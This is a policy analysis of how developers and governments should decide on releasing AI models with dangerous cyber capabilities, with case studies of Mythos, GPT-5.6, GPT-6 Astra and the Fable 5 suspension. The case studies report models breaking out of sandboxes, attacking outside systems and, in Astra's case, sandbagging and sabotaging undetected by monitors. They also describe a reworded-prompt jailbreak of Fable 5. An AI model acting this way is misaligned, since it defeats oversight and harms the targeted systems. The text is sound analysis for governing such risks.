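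The argument's structure also affects how sure the reader should be. If the argument needs five independent claims to be true and each has a 90% chance, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of holding (0.9⁵). The argument is stronger where one safeguard backs up another and the two fail for unrelated reasons. A reviewer should mark which claims are essential and which are backups.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage advocacy. Their writers start from the conclusion that the release is acceptable and then look for support, and they usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries where companies presented safety evidence selectively. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before it came off the market. ICD 203 forbids intelligence analysts to shape an assessment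 to promote a policy, which is the open purpose of a safety case.

It is fair to say that a safety case is advocacy, but that isn't a reason to abandon the format. Courts also rely on advocates, and this works because they hear both sides. A reviewer could ask someone independent, with the same access to the test results, to write the strongest case against release. In a 30-day review, this might take a week away from testing. A quicker precaution is to keep the finding and the safety case in separate documents, so that the official reads what the model can do before reading why its developer thinks that is acceptable.

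### Public summary, confidential report, classified annex

A developer that must publish by law and pass a government review will need more than one version of its finding. The public summary can give the conclusion, the likelihood and most of the technical record. The confidential report adds material that would help attackers or competitors, such as full transcripts and working jailbreaks. A classified annex covers what only the government knows, such as whether a foreign intelligence service already has better hacking tools.

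The public version can leave things out, but it shouldn't reach a different conclusion. Suppose the annex shows that the most worrying foreign service would gain nothing from the model, and reviewers lower their risk estimate for that reason. The public summary should then include a statement that the conclusion depends partly on classified information. Otherwise outside experts will reasonably decide that the conclusion doesn't follow from the public evidence.

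When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The statement needs to specify what the body checked and what it found, as in "CAISI read the 12 transcripts we withheld and agrees that none contains a working exploit." A vaguer statement, such as "CAISI has reviewed our evaluations", could mean that somebody there read the summary. Developers can also publish a sample test question with the pathogen's name and the key steps blacked out, which still shows readers roughly how hard the test was.

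Intelligence documents often mark each paragraph with its classification, such as "(U)" for unclassified. Writers who mark an AI finding this way from the first draft can produce the public version quickly. They should also keep facts about the model out of the classified annex wherever possible, because the developer's staff may not have the clearance to read it and correct mistakes.

### Warning the people who have to defend themselves

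Even a good finding can't help a hospital that never hears about it. Software security handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's owner privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. This is harder with a dangerous skill in an AI model, because no single owner can repair the problem. If a model is good at attacking old medical equipment, thousands of hospitals and dozens of manufacturers may have to act.

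O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearinghouse that would receive early evidence of dual-use capabilities and guide how developers, government agencies and other companies share information. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, from IAPS, the think tank that produced the proposal, asked Congress to assign this role to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department. Developers of advanced models would have to report their dual-use test results to BIS, and named agencies would lead working groups on particular threats. The full memo, which the Federation of American Scientists published, argues that no part of government is clearly responsible for responding to specific kinds of AI-powered threat.

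The drawback of reporting to BIS is that it administers export controls, so a developer that reported a dangerous skill would give evidence to an agency that can restrict its sales. Developers have had more reason to worry about this since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. They would probably report more candidly to a body without such powers, but that body could do less in response.

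Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a broader system, with standard flaw reports and a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes them to everyone affected. The reports would cover problems ranging from bad mental health advice to non-consensual intimate images, so the center would need a separate, faster route for reports about weapons.

Part of this now exists in the Treasury's clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409, which deals with software flaws that AI models find. If Larch 4 found a flaw in one infusion pump's software, the clearinghouse would be the natural place to report it. A finding that Larch 4 is good at breaking into infusion pumps in general fits less well, because there is no particular flaw to patch. Biology is further behind. An article in War on the Rocks argues that government and industry have no established mechanism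 for sharing information about biological risks from AI. A developer can give its results to CAISI, but then the warning reaches only the government.

Whoever passes on a warning should include only what the recipient can use. A hospital's security staff need to know which equipment is at risk, what to change and how soon, but they don't need the prompts that produced the attack.

### A specimen finding

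The finding below is about 250 words long and entirely invented. It uses the earlier example of criminals trying to take control of a hospital's main servers, with an agreed threshold of 40% of attempts.

| Part | Finding | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | By 15 April 2027, officials must decide whether to ask the developer of Larch 4 to delay its public release, planned for 1 May. | The authors recommend no answer, because it also depends on costs that they haven't studied. |
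| Judgement | Without its safeguards, Larch 4 very likely (80–95%) lets criminals with little skill take control of a weakly defended hospital's servers in at least 40% of attempts. They manage about 30% with their present tools. | This names the attacker, the target and the baseline. The range in brackets is the probability that the judgement is right, and the other figures are success rates. |
| Confidence | Our confidence is moderate. The trial was well run, but our practice network was simpler than a real hospital's. | The confidence level has its own sentence, with a reason. |
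| Evidence | Our laboratory, which is independent of the developer, tested the release version in February with classifiers off. Volunteers with Larch 4 succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts (55%; 95% interval 42–68%). Volunteers without it succeeded in 18 of 60. We excluded three attempts because the network crashed, two of them with Larch 4. | The interval allows only for chance. On that basis alone the authors could have written "almost certain", but they also allowed for the simple network. |
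| Assumption | We assume that determined criminals can bypass the safeguards. The developer estimates that this takes an expert two weeks. We have not checked. | If the assumption is wrong, the public release is much less dangerous. The developer also benefits from a high estimate. |
| Alternative | Larch 4 may have exploited a fault that real hospitals lack. This is very unlikely (5–20%): we read 20 of the 33 successful transcripts and found no sign of it. | A reader with doubts can ask for the other 13. |
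| Not tested | We did not test networks with security staff on watch, or attacks longer than eight hours. | Staff on watch might stop the attack, and more time might help it, so the two gaps point in opposite directions. |
| Earlier view | In October we judged Larch 3 unlikely to reach this threshold, which has not changed. | The new judgement reflects a different model, not a lower bar. |
| What would change our minds | A success rate below 40% in our repeat trial, due on 8 April, would lower our estimate. A public jailbreak would make the danger more urgent. | The repeat trial ends a week before the decision, so the official can wait for it. |

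## Choosing the form of release from the evidence

Officials who read the specimen finding on Larch 4 have to decide whether to ask for a delay. The developer could release the model to everyone on 1 May, keep it back, or open it to a limited group, such as five hospital suppliers or 5,000 security professionals, with different safeguards for each. Wider access helps more people, but it needs better evidence because it is harder to take back.

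### Six forms of release

| Form of release | Who gains | What the developer can still reverse | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff, who can study the model and build safeguards | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the weights or the model attacks an outside system | Tests of what the model does unasked; proof that containment, monitoring and protection of the weights work |
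| Government and a few defenders | Security agencies, and the owners of widely used software | Access, but not what partners have already learned about unpatched flaws | All of the above, capability tests with the safeguards off, and a check that each partner can protect its account and repair what it finds |
| Vetted users | Security firms, hospitals, independent researchers | Access, one account at a time | All of the above, and tests of whether a criminal could pass the vetting or take over an account |
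| General access with safeguards | Everyone for ordinary work; defenders as far as the safeguards allow | The developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, at some cost to honest customers | All of the above, and outside tests of the safeguards, including how often they block honest work and how fast the developer fixes a bypass |
| General access with few safeguards | Everyone, including attackers | The developer can withdraw the model, but not undo attacks that have already happened | Good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that attackers already have the same help |
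| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers, permanently | Nothing | The same evidence, for the model as it would be after someone removed its safeguards, trained it further and gave it better tools |

Internal use is the easiest option to stop, but it still requires evidence because a model can cause harm before it is released. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased OpenAI model.

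Vetted access can involve very different levels of checking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. An independent bug hunter can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations, allows up to 75 users, and requires background checks and evidence such as a testing accreditation. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

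Stricter checks make sense for people who could do more harm. But applicants attest to many of the required security controls themselves, and a dishonest applicant could lie. A developer that relies on vetting could have testers apply under false pretences and report how many were approved.

A developer can also let people use a dangerous skill through a narrower product. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning tool, Claude Security, even if they are outside the verification programme. The tool gives a company a list of flaws in its own code without giving it a general hacking assistant. A criminal might still submit someone else's code, so the developer would need to check for that.

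### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer of Larch 4 compares three options for the four months from 1 May to 31 August: a full release with the present safeguards, access for vetted defenders only, and a delay with no outside access. Whichever option it chooses, it plans a full release in September.

With a full release, defenders who use the model prevent $40 million of harm a month, and criminals who get past the safeguards cause $50 million. With vetted access, defenders prevent only $16 million, because most small hospitals don't have the model. Criminals with stolen accounts cause $4 million. A delay has neither effect.

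| Total over four months, in $ million | Full release | Vetted access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that defenders prevent | +160 | +64 | 0 |
| Harm from misuse | −200 | −16 | 0 |
| **Net, with no rival model** | **−40** | **+48** | **0** |
| Net, if a rival arrives after two months | +20 | +40 | 0 |
| Net, if a rival arrives after one month | +50 | +36 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Criminals can then use that model, so Larch 4 adds no further misuse. Some defenders use it too, but many hospitals refuse to, so Larch 4 keeps half its defensive value. If the rival arrives after one month, full release loses $10 million in May and gains $20 million in each of the next three months. Vetted access gains $12 million in May and $8 million in each of the next three months. Full release overtakes vetted access if the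 rival arrives within about six weeks.

The developer won't know when the rival will arrive. If it fully releases the model because it expects a rival that never comes, it ends up $88 million worse off than with vetted access. If it chooses vetted access and the rival arrives after one month, it ends up only $14 million worse off than with a full release. Assuming these are the only two possibilities and the developer can't change course before September, it should choose a full release only if it is more than 86% sure the rival will arrive. A developer that justifies a full release by arguing that someone else will release a similar model soon therefore needs strong evidence.

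Better safeguards could also make a full release the best option. With no rival, they would have to cut the harm of misuse from $50 million a month to less than $28 million. But strict safeguards hinder defenders too. If they reduced the defensive benefit by a quarter, to $30 million a month, the harm of misuse would have to fall below $18 million.

Delay is the better choice only if vetted access does more harm than good. This would happen if vetted accounts caused more than $16 million of harm a month, or if the partners repaired so few flaws that they prevented less than $4 million of harm. Needing time to improve the safeguards is a weak reason to delay, because the developer gets the same four months under vetted access. A stronger reason is that the model might attack someone without being asked, which vetting the users would not prevent.

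The totals also stop in August, but repairs made before then would continue to protect hospitals afterwards, which favours vetted access. This lasting benefit would be much smaller in biology, because nobody can vaccinate people against a new disease within four months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic chose how to release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had unusually direct evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw that the model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a computer. Anthropic's security researchers wrote that more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. The company also had no safeguards it trusted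 to stop misuse. A public release would therefore have let criminals use the model to look for the same flaws while nearly all were still open.

Anthropic instead limited the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, working in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

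The project has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. But open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

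The gap was still large in November. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that its Claude models had found in open-source software over the previous year. It had reported 5,087 of these to maintainers, who had patched 629 (12%). False alarms explain little of the gap, because outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. According to the company, the main limit was the time people needed to check and report each finding. Maintainers may also not have had time to fix the most recently reported flaws.

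Critics have questioned the figures. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust it without details. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard's headline count was 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. He also found that, among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but anyone can check his comparison against the ledger. Any count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings is therefore probably too high.

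Others thought the access was too narrow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who said a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic partly agreed, since it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview.

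The decision in April was reasonable given the unpatched flaws and the lack of safeguards. But the results suggest that a developer should choose early partners partly by how fast they can repair software, and should help those who can't do so quickly. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August that gives usage credits to open-source developers. The credits may help a volunteer write patches, but someone still has to check those patches.

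### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI had weaker evidence of danger for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the most capable version found bugs and some parts of an exploit in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's browser. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions, and OpenAI judged it below the Critical level. But it did about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with roughly a third of the output. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned safeguards for a general release.

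The government asked OpenAI for a narrower launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the flaws such models find.

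OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process a "long-term default". It argued that the limits kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The general release followed on 9 July.

The objection is strong against a permanent system, because a list of 20 partners can include only a tiny share of the organisations that have to defend themselves. It is much weaker against a single 13-day delay. OpenAI also loses sales while a model is restricted, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

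It is harder to tell what the 13 days achieved. OpenAI said it would use the preview to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still work, but its announcement didn't specify a result that would lead the company to extend the preview or end it early. Officials who ask for a similar delay could make it more useful by agreeing on such a result beforehand.

### GPT-6 Astra: from August to September

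OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it collected more evidence over the following weeks. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. When someone opened a web file, the attack ran commands on their computer. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

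Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, with more defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had also tested the safeguards with jailbreak requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

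This evidence has weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of the jailbreak requests got past the model's own refusals, so the public release depends on the classifiers and account monitoring behind them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring to catch unauthorised actions, so one of the protections it added for the release is less reliable. The company says that it saw this mostly when it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor.

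Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent by a company's own software stops.

Astra had the most alarming test results of these three models, yet it reached the public two days after OpenAI rated it Critical, while Mythos Preview never had a general release. Capability scores alone do not explain these decisions. Much of the difference came from the evidence about safeguards, because Anthropic had none it trusted in April and OpenAI believed in September that it had enough. But OpenAI both tested Astra's safeguards and judged them good enough, and a release that depends so heavily on safeguards needs outside tests too.

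### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer block misuse or reverse the release, and those abilities are two of the main reasons for accepting a risk. The tests therefore have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Suppose a model takes over a test network in 20% of attempts, and in 45% after someone spends $10,000 training it to hack. If the agreed threshold is 40%, the reviewer has to judge the release by the 45% figure. The reviewer also has to leave a margin for tools that don't exist yet, since people will still have the weights when those tools arrive.

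A developer can also stage this decision by offering the model through its own service for a few months, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. Moonshot's 11-day plan for Kimi K3 left the developer and defenders little time to learn.

There is a good case for openness. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its data private, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default. Nobody can withdraw the hospital's access, whereas Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme. A government order can also cut off customers, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Researchers can test an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission, which would partly answer Schneier's complaint about having to trust Anthropic. Open models can also be much cheaper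 to run, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was in UK AISI's tests.

Openness also limits the power of a few companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small water company in a poor country is unlikely to gain access by lobbying.

These benefits are strongest for models that add little to what attackers already have. Releasing the weights of the first model with a new and dangerous skill also creates a risk that nobody can later reduce. The fair comparison for an open-weight model is with what a criminal can use today, such as earlier open-weight models and closed models with cheap jailbreaks. Showing that it is weaker than the best closed models isn't enough, because those models may have the same skill behind safeguards that cost thousands of dollars to break, and the open-weight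 model would offer it without them.

### What a restriction buys if rivals soon catch up

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between early August and early November. Closed models can catch up faster. In June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol as equal to it on one exploit test. Earlier that month, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

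If the gap is this short, a restriction mainly gives maintainers time to repair software. How useful that time is depends on who does the repairs. An organisation like Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in one release. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, a volunteer working on one flaw at a time could fix about 9 in four months or 15 in seven. If the model found 30 serious flaws in the volunteer's library, at least half would still be unfixed when an open-weight rival was released. In that case, more reviewers and maintainers might do more good than another month of restriction.

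A temporary restriction can be worthwhile even if nobody repairs anything. In the Larch 4 example, each month of vetted access before a rival model arrives prevents $46 million of misuse, but hospitals without access lose $24 million of defensive benefit. Once the rival is available, the misuse has mostly moved to that model, but those hospitals still lose the defensive benefit.

UK AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it is weak evidence of how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is also an average of recent experience, and a single release could suddenly close the gap.

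### When to revise the decision

A release decision is based on one version of a model, its safeguards and the alternatives available at the time. The developer and the reviewer should write down what would make them tighten or loosen access, ideally before the release, when the developer does not yet have customers it could lose.

**New training.** A developer should repeat the relevant tests after further training, because the model may gain new skills or behave differently. The new results can also support wider access. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, on tasks that usually required escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This large improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use, because Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent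 Claude models that it was being tested.

Changes to the safeguards need the same attention. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, the classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than they had with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, honest users gain a great deal. But weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests, so the claim has to be tested with new attempts to break the safeguards.

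The parties can agree in advance that if a jailbreak above a certain severity is found, the developer will close the affected function to unverified users until an outsider has tested the fix. This is less drastic than withdrawing the whole model, so a developer is more likely to do it quickly. If the model's weights are open, the only remaining response is to warn defenders.

**Observed misuse.** A harmful incident doesn't always mean the release decision was wrong. The developer of Larch 4, for example, expected vetted access to cause $4 million of harm a month. If the harm rose above $16 million a month and stayed there, vetted access would be doing more harm than good, and the developer should suspend it. The developer can apply this threshold only if someone notices the misuse. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, even though the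 company's own models had carried it out.

**Rivals catching up.** A closed rival with strong safeguards changes little for criminals, but a weakly protected or open-weight rival gives them the skill anyway. Restrictions on the first model then mostly hold back defenders. In the worked example, the developer should switch from vetted access to a full release as soon as such a rival appears. If the rival appears after one month, this plan gains $12 million in May and $20 million in each of the next three months, for a total of $72 million, compared with $50 million for a full release from the start. Vetted access is therefore the better opening choice even with an early rival, provided the developer can switch at once. Each month of delay in noticing the rival and switching costs $12 million, so the developer should have the safeguards and approvals for a full release ready beforehand.

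## When government stops a release: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that this was the first time it had done so. Officials acted within about a day of a warning about the model's safeguards and published no evidence. The developer thought the officials had misunderstood what they were shown.

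### Three days on sale

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a claim from Anthropic's side that the company had told officials about the planned date several times and that they did not object. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

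On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

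Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered people abroad, many foreign citizens living in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. American users could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. That explanation is plausible, although Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

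Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Press accounts put the length of the suspension at two and a half to three weeks, partly because they measure different periods. The controls lasted 18 days. The approved organisations waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5, and Fable 5's users were without it for about 19 days.

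### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon declined to discuss its findings. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice about security risks. The best public description of the findings comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read the report after Anthropic sent it to her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Such a script can also help an attacker, because it may have to trigger the flaw to check that the repair works.

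Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, described a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she signed an open letter against the controls, which more than 80 security executives and experts signed. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. By Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. Their signatures show that defenders valued the model,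 but they are weak evidence that the bypass was harmless.

Anthropic reported that in its own tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It also reported that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute that was costing it money, and its announcement does not give the number of attempts.

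The comparison also can't show whether the bypass unlocked something more dangerous, because a task that eight weaker models can all do is too easy to reveal it. A better test would use the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

UK AISI had already made more worrying progress against the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a 9 June post by Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team. Within hours, the team had a jailbreak that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps with tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found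 a universal jailbreak was compatible with his account, but much more reassuring. It isn't clear whether American officials considered his post.

Anthropic reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for the order, because those same safeguards had alarmed the government.

### What the government said

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but he gave no facts to support it. Officials later offered other reasons, mostly anonymously.

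A White House official said the administration had presented Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks found it hard to see how a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could not be serious (New Kerala, 2026).

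Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible reason, a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how officials knew. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

A third explanation is the company's conduct. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in an interview (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

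Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not describe any finding by CAISI.

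These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can repair a bypass, and it can respond to a hostile user by closing the account and investigating. An executive's rudeness or overconfidence does not increase the model's hacking ability, though a company's failure to cooperate may give officials reason to doubt its promises.

The government and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order, but outsiders can't check his denial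 because the evidence is secret.

### The case for acting fast

There was still a good case for acting on partial evidence. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, and Amazon was reporting a hole in them. Amazon's warning was more credible because, as a major investor in Anthropic, it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Attackers could have been using the hole while the two sides argued about how serious it was. The government could also reverse a suspension within days, unlike a break-in at a hospital or a bank.

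Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of suspension costs users and defenders $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm if the bypass really unlocks Mythos's abilities. The suspension is then worthwhile on any day when officials think there is more than a 10% chance that the bypass does so. With a warning from Amazon and some support from the NSA, they could easily have believed the chance was that high on the Friday evening.

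But the suspension remained worthwhile only as long as officials kept believing this. Anthropic said on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Government testers could probably have checked that claim within a few days. If it was true, officials should have lowered the estimate, and they would then have needed new evidence to justify the second and third weeks of the suspension.

Anthropic mainly objected that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to justify a recall, all new releases would stop. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable answer, since a jailbreak matters more when the model is more dangerous. But it holds only if the jailbreak gives access to the more dangerous abilities, and Amazon's researchers apparently did not show that it did.

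### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

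Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal powers. The first is a regulation on military intelligence use by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

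The regulation is a poor fit for an order that also applied to a nurse in Manchester. A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. When someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 it also said that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and the rule on foreigners inside the United States applies only to releases. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the House would hardly have needed to do this if the law already covered such use.

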